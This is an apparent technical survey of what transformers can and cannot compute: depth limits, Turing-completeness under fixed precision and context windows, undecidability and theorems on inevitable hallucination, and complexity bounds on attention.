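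How well the model handles chains longer than those it trained on depends on the kind of change. If only one change leads from any given state to any other, as with turning a clock hand by some number of hours, it handles much longer chains. With shuffles of five cups, many changes can have the same effect on one cup, and 24 of the 120 possible shuffles move the second cup to the last place. Attention then spreads to irrelevant parts of the text, and the model handles chains only a constant factor longer. Huang and colleagues prove that the model can overcome this by training on its own solutions, because each round doubles the length it can handle, so ten rounds would multiply the length by about 1,000.

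The proof covers one layer, synthetic chains and an idealised training process, so we can't use it to predict how a large model will do on multiplication. It does show that failure on longer inputs, which Dziri and colleagues saw in GPT-3, is not a general property of models that write one token at a time.

### How much of the failure the depth limit explains

The depth limit explains little of the trouble with multiplication. To multiply two three-digit numbers, a model can compute the nine one-digit products in parallel, and adding the columns and carrying takes perhaps ten dependent steps. Even a small model has more layers than that. The majority problem is stronger evidence against the depth explanation, because a single majority gate solves it, but GPT-5.2 could not do it reliably without reasoning. *Reasoning about Reasoning* analyses such problems with a theory in which each pass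 can gather only a limited amount of information from the input. On that account, written steps help because they let the model take in the input a little at a time, not because they add sequential depth.

Limited depth also cannot explain failures by models that write out their steps, since each step needs only a shallow pass. Those failures more likely come from small errors that accumulate. If a six-digit multiplication takes 100 elementary steps (an invented figure) and a model gets each right 98% of the time without checking its work, it finishes correctly 13% of the time, close to R1-14B's 14%. A model that corrects its mistakes does better, which may be one reason reasoning models use so many tokens.

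The limit matters most for long chains without a known shortcut, such as repeated squaring. If a model with 100 layers could do one squaring per layer, it could not do 1,000 squarings in a single pass unless a shortcut exists, and neither more training nor any practical amount of extra width would change that. With written steps, it could do them in 1,000 short passes. A sequence of shuffles needs less depth, because a model can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, and 18 rounds of pairing are enough for 256,000 of them. A wrong answer without written steps is therefore evidence of a depth limit only if the problem needs more dependent steps than the model has layers, and most published arithmetic tests do not need that many.

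## One fixed model and inputs of any length

A model that writes out its steps can carry out long computations, provided it has room for the input and for everything it writes. Many papers assume unlimited room and conclude that transformers are Turing-complete, meaning they can run any algorithm. The idea has spread beyond theory, and a 2026 blog post from the Poggio Lab at MIT calls the transformer "a fully capable, programmable computer". The models people use have a fixed context window and fixed numerical precision, so most of the proofs do not apply to them directly.

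### What the 2019 proof assumes

A Turing machine has an unlimited tape. A class of systems is Turing-complete if, for every function that some Turing machine computes, a single member of the class computes it on inputs of every length. Even such systems cannot solve problems that no Turing machine can solve, such as deciding whether an arbitrary program will halt.

*On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Pérez, Marinković and Barceló, 2019) gave an early proof that transformers with a fixed number of parameters and no external memory are Turing complete. The full version, *Attention is Turing Complete* (Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic, 2021), uses one layer to encode the input and three to write the output. As in the later construction by Merrill and Sabharwal, the model writes one token for each step of the Turing machine and works out the position of the machine's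 head from the head's past moves.

Attention computes averages, so the model gets the average of the head's past moves instead of their sum. If the head has moved right 600 times and left 400 times, the average is 0.2, which after 1,000 steps means cell 200. For cell 202, the average would be 0.202. After a million steps, the averages for cells 200 and 202 differ by only 0.000002, so the model needs more digits to tell them apart. Pérez and colleagues therefore let it store numbers with as many digits as it needs. The number of bits grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only doubles it.

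They also proved that their transformer is not Turing-complete at fixed precision. Its only information about the order of its input is a code attached to each position. A 16-bit code has 65,536 possible values, so in any input with more tokens than that, at least two positions share a code. Swapping the tokens at those two positions cannot change the model's output, although a Turing machine can easily detect the swap.

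The proof also relies on hard attention. A 2026 model by Jiang and colleagues avoids it, but according to Brösamle and Eckstein, that model needs precision that grows in proportion to the number of simulated steps, and exponentially many tokens. If the text doubled in length with every step, simulating 100 steps would take about 10³⁰ tokens.

### Fixed systems and scaling families

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that most of these proofs concern a scaling family rather than a single model, with longer inputs going to models with larger windows or higher precision. A company that deploys a model runs a fixed system with three parts. The transformer has fixed weights, precision and window length. A decoding rule picks the next token from the model's probabilities. A context manager selects what the model reads at each step, which matters once the text outgrows the window.

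Almost all the proofs that Cui and colleagues reviewed let the window grow with the input, and most of those let it grow further to hold every token the model writes. Only two kept the precision constant. Cui and colleagues compare such results to a 1972 theorem by John Savage. If an algorithm solves a problem in T(n) steps, then for each input length n, some circuit with about T(n)² gates solves the problem for inputs of that length. The circuits grow with n, and the theorem does not show that any one of them is a universal computer.

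Their paper grew out of Hessameddin Akhlaghpour's blog post *Are Transformers Turing-Complete?* (2023, revised October 2024). Akhlaghpour reviewed sixteen papers and concluded that nobody had yet shown the standard transformer to be Turing-complete. Akhlaghpour counted eight papers whose proofs were about models that only resemble transformers.

### Counting the contents of a window

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a fixed window of a million tokens has 10 to the power 5,000,000 possible window contents, since each of the million places can hold any of 10⁵ tokens. If the decoding rule always picks the same token from the same probabilities, the next token depends only on what is in the window. A system that keeps nothing outside its window is therefore a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, and can decide only regular languages.

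If such a system wrote more tokens than there are possible window contents, it would have to return to an earlier window and then loop forever. No model will ever write that many. One that had written 1,000 tokens a second since the Big Bang would have produced about 4 × 10²⁰.

The limit on memory matters much sooner. Each token carries at most 16.6 bits, so a full window holds at most 16.6 million bits, or about 2 megabytes. Suppose the system reads a string of 20 million random bits, then a second string, and has to say whether the two are equal. There are more strings of that length than possible window contents, so at least two different first strings must leave the same contents behind. If the second string matches one of them, the system gives the same answer for both and is wrong in one case.

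This count does not depend on the number of parameters. A model with ten times as many parameters has the same number of possible window contents, whereas doubling the window squares that number. Parameters affect how well a model uses its window. Cui and colleagues suggest a link to scaling laws because the number of states in their version of the argument grows exponentially with the space needed for the window and for simulating the transformer, so a larger system could decide more complicated regular languages. But their simulation clears the transformer's workspace after every token, so only the window carries information forward.

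### What the context manager adds

Deployed systems often handle texts longer than the context window, and what they can decide depends on how they manage the context. Cui and colleagues consider simple context managers, which can keep tokens in a queue and move them around but cannot run programs of their own.

Coding assistants such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have commands that replace older text with a summary. In the version that Cui and colleagues analyse, a program loads input until the model's context window is full, has the model summarize the text, replaces the text with the summary, and loads more input. The system has constant memory, so it can decide regular languages at most. It can decide parity, because the summary only has to keep one bit, but it cannot check, for inputs of any length, whether two strings are equal, whether one string is the reverse of another, or whether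 one binary number is the sum of two others. A chat program that discards its oldest messages has the same limit.

Another manager keeps the whole text in a queue outside the window. The model reads the tokens at the front, and the manager removes the first one and adds the model's new token at the end. The queue stays as long as the input, so the system has linear memory. Cui and colleagues prove that, even with a window of two tokens, it can decide every problem that a Turing machine can solve in linear memory. The queue serves as the machine's tape, joined into a loop. The model goes round it repeatedly, copying most tokens and changing those near the machine's head. The transformer only has to look up the right output for each pair of tokens, which one layer with two attention heads can do.

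If the model can write two tokens for each one the manager removes, the queue can grow without limit. Schuurmans and colleagues proved in 2024 that such systems are Turing-complete, given a suitable lookup table. Cui and colleagues show that a transformer can produce any single token from a pair, and they sketch how the proof might extend to producing two tokens.

External memory has a similar effect. Schuurmans argued in 2023 that a fixed language model becomes Turing-complete when it can read and write such a memory. The argument relied on an experiment in which a real model carried out every basic operation of a Turing-complete language, rather than on a construction of the weights. *Neural Paging* (2026) describes how an agent could store a Turing machine's tape as blocks labelled with addresses and fetch them when needed. The memory must grow with the input and be at least as large as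 the tape that the machine uses. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026) treats the model as a fixed function and ranks agents in a hierarchy, finding that an agent's power depends on the memory attached to the model.

If the manager can run Python programs, the whole system is trivially Turing-complete whatever the transformer does, because the Python interpreter is. The model still has to write the right program to solve a given problem.

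### Window length as memory

*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) fixes the weights and precision and lets only the context window grow. Its construction simulates a Post machine, which uses a queue instead of a tape. At each step, the machine reads the oldest symbol and, following its rules, adds a new one at the end.

Suppose the machine has to decide whether a string contains as many 0s as 1s. The set of such strings is not a regular language. The machine can go round the string, crossing out one 0 and one 1 each round. The table shows the first round for the string 0 1 1 0, where $ marks the end and x marks a crossed-out bit.

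| Window, oldest symbol first | State | Symbol read | Symbol written | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 1 1 0 $ | Needs any bit | 0 | x | Needs a 1 |
| 1 1 0 $ x | Needs a 1 | 1 | x | Pair found |
| 1 0 $ x x | Pair found | 1 | 1 | Pair found |
| 0 $ x x 1 | Pair found | 0 | 0 | Pair found |
| $ x x 1 0 | Pair found | $ | $ | Needs any bit |

The second round crosses out the remaining pair. On the third round the machine meets only crosses, and when it reaches the $ it answers yes, after 15 steps in all. If it reached the $ while still searching for a bit's partner, it would answer no. The rules cover four states and four symbols, so a table with 16 entries is enough for strings of any length, and only the queue has to grow.

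In the transformer, the window serves as the queue, and each token records a symbol and the machine's state. Attention retrieves the symbol from the oldest token, and the feed-forward step looks up the rule. One layer with one attention head is enough. The position codes take only three values, which mark the newest token, the oldest token and all those in between. For a longer input, the formula for these codes must mark the oldest token at a greater distance, but the weights stay the same. Tokens that share a position code make the model of Pérez and colleagues fail, but they cause no problem here because the codes shift as the text grows, so each token in turn is marked as the oldest.

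Li and Wang prove that models of fixed size with a window of length s(n) can decide exactly the problems that Turing machines can solve with memory s(n), ignoring constant factors, as long as the window is at least as long as the input. Their construction shows that such a model can simulate a Turing machine with that much memory. Conversely, a Turing machine can simulate the model by keeping the latest s(n) tokens on its tape and computing the next token from them. This takes memory proportional to s(n) because the model's size is fixed.

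If the window grows as a fixed power of n, the model can solve every problem that needs only polynomial memory. These include evaluating quantified Boolean formulas, which a fixed number of layers provably cannot do in a single pass. Adding parameters without lengthening the window would not give the model this ability.

Earlier constructions needed a window that held every token the model had written, so its length depended on running time. For a string of 100,000 bits, the crossing-out procedure takes about 5 billion steps and would need a window of 5 billion tokens, while Li and Wang's construction needs a window of 100,001. The gap can be large in general, because Ryan Williams proved in 2025 that a Turing machine running for t steps needs only about √(t log t) memory. For 10¹² steps, that is around 6 million cells, ignoring constants.

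The shorter window makes the model slower, because it may have to go through the whole queue to imitate one step of a Turing machine. For a machine that uses a million cells and runs for a million steps, the model could have to write 10¹² tokens, which would take more than 300 years at 100 tokens a second. Li and Wang, in *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2026), reduce the number of tokens per step to s(n)^c, where s(n) is the number of cells and c can be any positive number if the model has enough layers and attention heads. With c = 0.1, ignoring constants, the same run takes about 4 million tokens, or 11 hours.

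### Memory inside and outside the window

Cui and colleagues classify Li and Wang's result as one about a scaling family, because the window grows with the input. Li and Wang call it Turing-completeness, because the weights do not grow. Their theorems are compatible, and they disagree about what to call the result.

| System | What grows with the input | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed window, summaries of older text | Nothing | Regular languages at most |
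| Fixed window, one new token per step joins a queue | The queue, up to the input's length | Exactly the problems solvable in linear memory |
| Fixed window, external memory to read and write | The external memory | Anything an algorithm can decide, if the memory is large enough |
| Fixed weights, window of length s(n) | The window | Exactly the problems solvable in memory s(n) |

A window as long as the input gives the same result as a queue of that length, since both provide linear memory. Cui and colleagues can keep the window at two tokens because their queue lies outside the transformer, whereas Li and Wang have no outside storage, so their window has to provide all the memory.

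Summaries limit a model only when its window is fixed. Brösamle and Eckstein let the summaries and the window grow with the memory that the simulated machine needs. Their model can then simulate any Turing machine that stays within that memory, writing only about as many tokens as the machine takes steps. In their Sudoku experiments, small models that summarised their search solved very hard puzzles, while models of the same size that wrote one long chain of reasoning did not. Summaries can help a trained model even though they add nothing to what a fixed system can decide in theory.

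### Whether the window is part of the model

Kolaitis and Sengupta justify leaving input length out of a transformer's parameters by comparing the transformer to a finite automaton, so the model stays the same as its window grows. This lets them say that a transformer with unlimited written steps simulates any Turing machine. They still treat precision as a resource that may grow with the input.

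The comparison with an automaton is incomplete because an automaton keeps only its current state as it reads, whereas the transformer can look back at the entire text, so its usable memory grows with the input. The convention allows this extra memory but does not count it.

There is still a good argument for the convention. The 2023 version of *Are Transformers Turing-Complete?* claimed that a finite-state machine could simulate any transformer, but Akhlaghpour later withdrew the claim. Attention sums over however many tokens the input has, and the weights set no maximum. Akhlaghpour also regards precision as an implementation choice, because anyone can run the same transformer with more digits.

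Whether to treat the context window as part of the model depends on the question. A researcher comparing architectures can reasonably leave the window out, because the same formula works at every length. A user whose document is longer than a deployed model's window cannot extend the window, so Cui and colleagues' fixed system is the right description for that user.

### The objection that every computer is finite

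One could object that the counting argument also applies to ordinary computers. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 137 billion bits, and so around 10 to the power 41 billion possible states. Strictly speaking, it is a finite automaton and would also fail to compare strings that are long enough, yet people still call it a general-purpose computer.

The reply is correct that finiteness alone does not make a transformer weaker than a laptop, and anyone who dismisses language models as "only" finite automata would have to dismiss laptops too. But the laptop has about 8,000 times as much memory as the million-token window, so it can easily compare two strings of 20 million bits, which a model that keeps only its window cannot do reliably.

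A laptop counts as general-purpose because its programs do not depend on how much memory it has. A program that compares two files works on larger files once someone adds a disk. Li and Wang's construction has this property, since a longer window requires only a new formula for the position codes. A trained model may not, because it may work badly on lengths it never saw in training, even though its architecture accepts longer inputs. Giving a model external storage is closer to adding a disk because the weights stay the same, but the model must read and write the storage correctly at every step, and a single mistake can ruin a long computation.

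Turing-completeness is also a weak sign of ability. A lookup table that reads two tokens at a time is Turing-complete if its queue can grow, but it could not answer an exam question unless someone wrote a program for it. Cui and colleagues therefore ask theorists to state how much time and memory a construction needs and whether a model could learn it.

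## Problems no program decides, and problems that take too long

A language model with enough external memory can run any algorithm, so it shares the limits of algorithms. Some problems have no algorithm, and others have only algorithms that take too long to run. Several papers conclude from these limits that language models will always make mistakes, however large they become. Most of the theorems behind these papers are sound, but they imply much less about real models than the titles suggest.

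### Halting and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program decides it. Suppose a program H did. Someone could then write a program D that reads the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text. D loops forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own text, it therefore stops only if H outputs "runs forever", and runs forever only if H outputs "stops". H is wrong either way, so it does not decide the problem.

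A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 extends this to any property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it has such a property. Sorting lists correctly is one example. From any program P, one can build a new program that first runs P and then sorts the list it was given. The new program sorts correctly exactly when P stops, so an algorithm that could always tell whether a program sorts correctly would also decide halting.

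Both theorems are about one program that must give the right answer for every program. For a particular program P, the answer is either yes or no, and a proof may well settle it.

### What extra size can store

A lookup table can record which programs in any finite set stop. For all programs of up to 20 bits, the table needs about two million bits. The same information can be computed from a much shorter string, the number of these programs that stop.

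Four toy programs show how this works. In each round, every program tries one number.

| Program | What it does | When it stops |
|---|---|---|
| A | Stops at the first number it tries | Round 1 |
| B | Counts up from 1 until it reaches a multiple of 7 | Round 7 |
| C | Starts at 1 and keeps adding 2 until the result is even | Never |
| D | Counts up from 1 until x² + x + 41 is not a prime number | Round 40 |

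A machine given only the fact that exactly three of the four programs stop can find out which ones by running them side by side. After round 7, A and B have stopped, and the machine cannot yet determine which of the others will. In round 40, D reaches 1,681, which is 41 × 41, and stops. That makes three, so C runs forever. This method does not use the fact that C only produces odd numbers. The count has to be exact. Given a count of two, the machine would wrongly report after round 7 that D runs forever, and given a count of four, it would never finish, because C never stops.

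For four programs, the count takes 3 bits and the list of answers takes 4, so the count is only one bit shorter. For all programs of up to 20 bits, the count takes 21 bits and the list takes about two million. A count of n + 1 bits is enough to work out the answer for every program of up to n bits. Complexity theorists call such a string advice. It depends only on the length of the input and helps with every input of that length.

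This method can take a very long time, because the machine has to wait for the slowest program that stops. No computable function bounds this wait for every n. If one did, a program could decide whether any other program halts by running it for that many steps and answering "runs forever" if it had not stopped. The wait grows very quickly with the size of the machine. A group of volunteers proved in 2024 that among Turing machines with five states and two symbols that start on an empty tape, the slowest one that stops takes 47,176,870 steps. With six states, the slowest takes more steps than a tower of fifteen 10s, each the exponent of the one below. The number of six-state machines that stop would fit in fewer than 60 bits, but no physical computer could run the machines until that many had stopped.

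Gregory Chaitin showed that n binary digits are enough to tell a machine which programs of up to n bits stop, and that no much shorter string would do. He defined the halting probability as the chance that a program stops if coin flips choose its bits until they form a complete program. Suppose a machine is given the first n binary digits of this number. It runs all programs side by side and adds 2⁻ᵏ to a total whenever a program of k bits stops. Once the total reaches the given digits, any program of up to n bits that is still running will never stop, because stopping would push the total above the halting probability. The machine can then collect everything that the programs of up to n bits print, and print something different. If a program much shorter than n bits could compute those digits, or find out in any other way which programs of up to n bits stop, a few extra lines would make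 it print something that no program of up to n bits prints, although it would be such a program itself.

A program of n bits can therefore determine at most about n bits of the halting probability. By the same reasoning, a program that decides halting for every program of up to n bits must be about n bits long. A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so in principle it could store the number of programs of up to about 16 trillion bits that halt, but it could not decide halting for every program up to a much greater length. Each additional bit of storage extends the program length that can be decided by roughly one bit.

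No algorithm can compute the right count of halting programs for every n, because such an algorithm could be used to decide whether any given program halts. A series of increasingly large models could store all the counts, as a non-uniform family of circuits could. But a training procedure is a program, so it cannot produce the whole series unless someone supplies information about which programs halt.

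### Theorems that errors are inevitable

In research on language models, a hallucination is a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, define it more broadly. They assume that every input has exactly one correct output, given by a computable function, and that a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one input wrong.

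Their proof uses the same trick as Turing's. List all the models and all the questions, and define the truth so that it differs from model 1's answer to question 1, from model 2's answer to question 2, and so on. With three models and invented answers, this gives:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | yes | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | yes | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | no |
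| Truth | no | no | yes |

Each model in the list is wrong about the question with the same number. Further training does not prevent this, because the list treats each stage of training as a separate model. Xu and colleagues then show that each model makes infinitely many errors by choosing a true answer to each question that differs from the answers of all the models listed up to that point. The first model is then wrong about every question, the second about every question from the second onward, and so on. They conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination from real models, because the formal world of their theorem is part of the real world.

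That conclusion is too strong, because these proofs define the correct answers in terms of the models. For a single model, the correct answers can come from a function that always gives a different answer from the model's. That function is computable, so some other program answers every question correctly. The theorem shows that no model is right in every possible world, but facts about chemistry or history don't depend on which model we test.

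Xu and colleagues also give a more natural-looking example. For every model, there is a computable ordering of items, such as a ranking of films, for which the model gets some comparisons wrong even after training on others. The model fails more from missing information than from limited computing power. If nothing in the training data determines whether one film ranks above another, a model that has to answer can only guess.

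*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) gives a stronger argument, because it uses the halting problem, where the truth does not depend on the model. Suppose a model answered every halting question with "stops" or "runs forever" and was wrong on only finitely many. Someone could store the corrections in a table and check it before asking the model. Together, the table and the model would decide the halting problem, which is impossible, so any model that answers every halting question is wrong on infinitely many of them.

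Their proof of a more general theorem, that some computable truth makes every model in a list wrong infinitely often, contains a mistake. They assign question k to model number k mod (k + 1), intending to return to each model infinitely often. But that remainder is always k, so they prove only one error per model. The theorem still holds, because Xu and colleagues prove it correctly. Using a sequence that keeps returning to every model, such as 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2, and so on, would also repair the proof.

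Mohsin and colleagues add a counting argument about models of limited size. There are at most 2 to the power 1.6 × 10¹³ different models of 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. There are more yes-or-no functions than that on strings of 44 bits, so most of these functions match no model of this size. But nearly all of them are tables without any pattern, and an entry in such a table resembles an arbitrary fact, such as someone's date of birth. The argument is therefore relevant to memorising facts, but much less relevant to skills with short rules, such as parity, which a program of a few lines computes for any string.

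### What the theorems leave open

These limits apply to every computer. By Rice's theorem, no virus scanner can flag every program that would do damage and clear every program that would not, and no debugging tool can find every fault without false alarms. People still use both daily. The halting problem gives no more reason to distrust language models than to distrust any other software.

A system can also decline to answer. Mohsin and colleagues assume that the model always chooses between "stops" and "runs forever". A program that may also answer "don't know" can avoid errors by giving the other two answers only when it has a proof. By the halting theorem, it must then sometimes answer "don't know". Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but point out that a useful one has to answer some unseen questions. They also exclude systems that get outside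 knowledge or use tools, because these receive information about the truth other than through training examples.

No program can decide, for every loop that anyone could write, whether it will end. Mohsin and colleagues suggest that users naturally run into undecidability, for instance by asking whether a loop in their code will end. But a user asks about one loop, and a short argument is often enough to answer, such as that a counter rises by one each time and the loop ends when it reaches 100.

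A model can be wrong on infinitely many inputs and still rarely make an error. If half of all questions are one word long, a quarter are two words long, an eighth are three, and so on, then a model that is right about every question of up to 20 words and wrong about all longer ones errs on only about one question in a million. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove that enough good training data can make the probability of error as small as one likes, even for problems on which every model must be wrong on infinitely many inputs. They conclude that failures in practice come from the data or the algorithms, not from limits on what is computable.

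Their theorem assumes nothing about the structure of language or of the truth, so it may require an enormous amount of data. If facts followed no pattern, a model would have to see nearly every likely question in training. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible questions of 20 words. The theorem therefore does not show that any achievable amount of training makes errors rare, but it does show that computability cannot be the reason a chatbot gets a date wrong.

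Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, objects that the inevitability theorems do not establish how much failure to expect on a given task. He proposes a reliability ceiling, the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input resolves. Formal proofs, arithmetic and code with complete specifications have a ceiling of 1, because the problem statement determines the correct answers. Creative writing has a lower ceiling, since readers disagree about what is good. The ceiling does not account for computation. A halting question also has a ceiling of 1, because the program's text determines whether it stops, yet no program can answer all such questions.

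### Searching for proofs and checking them

Every step in a formal proof follows a fixed rule, so a program can check the proof. A program can also generate all possible proofs in order of length and check each one until it finds a proof of a given statement or of its negation. If neither has a proof, the search never ends. If the axioms are sound, any answer the search gives is correct. But the search cannot settle every statement, because it could then decide whether any program halts by looking for a proof that the program halts or a proof that it doesn't.

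AI systems made this kind of search far more efficient in 2026, though they guess at promising arguments instead of trying every proof. Quanta Magazine reported that in September OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents to prove that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down, and that the proof checker Lean accepted the proof. Scientific American wrote that Lean's check all but guarantees that the proof is correct. This result does not conflict with the halting theorem, which rules out a method that settles every statement, because the agents had to prove only one.

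OpenAI's October 2026 release also shows how a system can leave questions open. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, the company gave a model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families. The problems it did not solve have no manuscript, so they do not count as errors. OpenAI later withdrew three manuscripts, all from the group without Lean proofs. Some of the results concern Hilbert's tenth problem, which is about whether any program can solve a certain type of equation. A system can prove a problem undecidable even though no system can decide it.

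Checking answers works less well outside mathematics and code, for reasons that have little to do with undecidability. No program can verify a historical claim or a medical diagnosis from the text alone, so in those fields a system has to rely on evidence or admit uncertainty.

### The argument from the cost of one pass

Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue in *Hallucination Stations* that a model cannot correctly carry out a task in its prompt if the task needs more operations than the model performs. A model does the same amount of arithmetic on every input of a given length. They put this at about N² × d operations, where N is the number of input tokens and d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. Their theorem states that a model will "unavoidably hallucinate" on a task whose number of operations grows as n³ or faster, where n is smaller than N. They also conclude that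 agents cannot check each other's work on such tasks.

By their own measurement, Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, performs 109,243,372,873 operations in a single pass on any input of 17 tokens. A task that takes n³ steps with n below 17 needs at most 4,096 steps, so the model does more than 20 million times as much arithmetic as the task requires. The model performs about 6.4 billion operations per token, or two for each of its 3.2 billion parameters. For short inputs, the number of operations depends on the number of parameters, and the N² term becomes the larger part only at tens of thousands of tokens.

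Matrix multiplication, one of the paper's main examples, does not support the theorem. The schoolbook method for two n × n tables of numbers takes about n³ multiplications. The prompt has to contain both tables, so N is at least 2n² and N² is at least 4n⁴. For n = 10, the task takes about 1,000 multiplications, while the formula N² × d gives at least 40,000 × d operations. The model also needs at least n² passes, not one, to write out the n² numbers in the answer.

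Matrix multiplication does not require n³ steps. Volker Strassen found a faster method in 1969, and OpenAI's October release lowered the exponent to 2.25, though thezvi describes the new method as not yet practical. A known algorithm's running time is only an upper bound on the time a problem requires. Sikka and Sikka rely on the time hierarchy theorem, which shows that some problems solvable in n³ steps cannot be solved in n² steps, but not that any particular task with a familiar n³ method is one of them.

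The argument is weaker when the output is long. Another of Sikka and Sikka's examples is listing every string of k tokens from a small set, which takes exponentially many steps. But the list is also exponentially long, and a model performs a new pass for every token it writes, so its total work grows with the list. For 10-bit strings, it has to write 1,024 strings and makes at least 1,024 passes to do so. Sikka and Sikka say the model would also fail if asked only how many strings there are, but that number is 2¹⁰.

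Two reasons have been given for doubting that reasoning models escape the limit: each pass still does the same amount of computation, and the budget for reasoning tokens is too small. The first reason confuses the computation in one step with the total, since a model that writes enough steps can solve any polynomial-time problem, including those that take n³ steps. The second reason is correct for any fixed budget. The Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 disks. If each move took five tokens, a figure assumed for illustration, the solution would need a context window of more than five million tokens.

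An agent with tools can avoid even that by writing a short program and letting a computer print the moves. The agent's total computation then includes the computer's, which the N² × d formula leaves out. Sikka and Sikka accept that several models working together can do more than one model alone, and that other systems can support a model. Agents typically work in these ways, so these concessions remove most of the theorem's force against them.

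Their claim about verification fails because checking an answer often takes much less computation than finding it. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a matrix product without recomputing it. His method multiplies the claimed product by a random list of 0s and 1s, multiplies the second matrix by the same list and the first matrix by the result, then compares the two outcomes. For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, recomputing the product by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications, while each check takes three million. A wrong product passes one check with probability at most one half, so its chance of passing 20 independent checks is less than one in a million.

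Some answers are hard to check. Sikka and Sikka use the example of the travelling salesman problem, where a verifier has to confirm that no shorter route through a set of cities exists. They assume that the verifier compares every route, and 20 cities have about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes. But a program can check the claim by solving the problem again with a method that Michael Held and Richard Karp published in 1962, which takes about 400 million steps for 20 cities. The number of steps still more than doubles with each extra city, so no agent can check every claim of this type for large numbers of cities.

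A weaker version of the theorem is correct. A model that writes at most T tokens after an input of N tokens can do only a limited amount of computation, and the time hierarchy theorem guarantees that some problems need more. The same is true of any program with a time limit. To determine whether a particular task is out of reach, one has to know how many steps it needs and compare that with how many the whole system can run, including its tools.

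### Attention's running time and the hypotheses behind it

Sikka and Sikka assume that attention takes on the order of N² steps for an input of length N. Attention compares every pair of positions, so doubling the input length roughly quadruples the computation it requires. Theorists have asked whether a faster algorithm could produce the same output.

*On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (2022) proves that several kinds of attention need about N² steps, assuming the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis. The result concerns worst-case inputs and leaves open whether randomised algorithms could do better. If the score is a polynomial instead of an exponential, linear time is enough. In 2023 Josh Alman and Zhao Song found that an algorithm can approximate attention in almost linear time if the entries of the queries and keys stay well below √(log N). Once the entries reach about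 √(log N), no algorithm can do this in N^1.9 steps, or N to any other fixed power below 2, assuming the same hypothesis.

In 3-SAT, the input is a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them. Trying every choice for n variables takes 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, is that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(εn) steps for some fixed ε above zero. The strong version, which implies the ordinary one, is that the best possible running time gets arbitrarily close to 2ⁿ as the clauses get longer.

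A method called split-and-list reduces satisfiability to comparing pairs of strings. It divides the n variables into two halves and lists all 2^(n/2) choices of values for each half. For each choice, it writes a string with one bit per clause, which is 1 if the choice does not satisfy that clause. A choice from one half and a choice from the other together satisfy the formula if no position has a 1 in both strings. For the formula "(x or y) and (not x or y)", the strings for x are 01 if it is true and 10 if it is false, and the strings for y are 00 if it is true and 11 if it is false. So y must be true, and x can be either.

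Finding such a pair among two lists is the orthogonal vectors problem. An algorithm that solved it for lists of M strings in M^1.9 steps would settle satisfiability in about 2^(0.95n) steps, because M is 2^(n/2), and this would contradict the strong hypothesis. Attention can search for such pairs because its scores measure how well two vectors match. If the numbers in the vectors are large enough, the exponential makes a single good match outweigh all the others in the average, so a fast and accurate algorithm for attention would also find orthogonal vectors quickly.

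### What lost its support in October 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted both hypotheses. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine et al., 2026) reports that the new algorithms count the solutions of a formula with n variables in 2^O(n log log n / √(log n)) steps. The exponent's share of n falls toward zero as n grows, which contradicts the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but it falls extremely slowly. Ignoring constants, the exponent is about 97% of n for a million variables, 66% for 2^100 variables and 13% for 2^10,000.

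The algorithms have no practical use yet. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) cites a note by Szeider on OpenAI's algorithm, with the phrase "exhaustive search below 2^131071" in the note's title. For comparison, the observable universe contains about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Neither refutation shows that P equals NP, because the new running times still grow faster than any power of n. Xu and colleagues list satisfiability among the problems that polynomial-time models cannot solve if P differs from NP, and the refutations do not disprove that assumption.

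Because the strong hypothesis is false, the bounds on attention no longer follow from it. But *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (2026) observes that the proof by Alman and Song uses the orthogonal vectors problem as an intermediate step, so their bound holds if one assumes directly that this problem needs about M² steps. Under the same assumption, the bounds in *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (2025) whose proofs use orthogonal vectors also hold.

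Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, explains why this assumption has not been refuted so far. A fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors would give a fast algorithm for satisfiability, but nobody knows how to turn a fast satisfiability algorithm into one for orthogonal vectors, so the new satisfiability algorithms do not speed up the search for pairs. For strings whose length is a fixed multiple c of log M, the best known method takes time M to the power 2 − 1/O(log c), and the saving in the exponent shrinks to zero as c grows.

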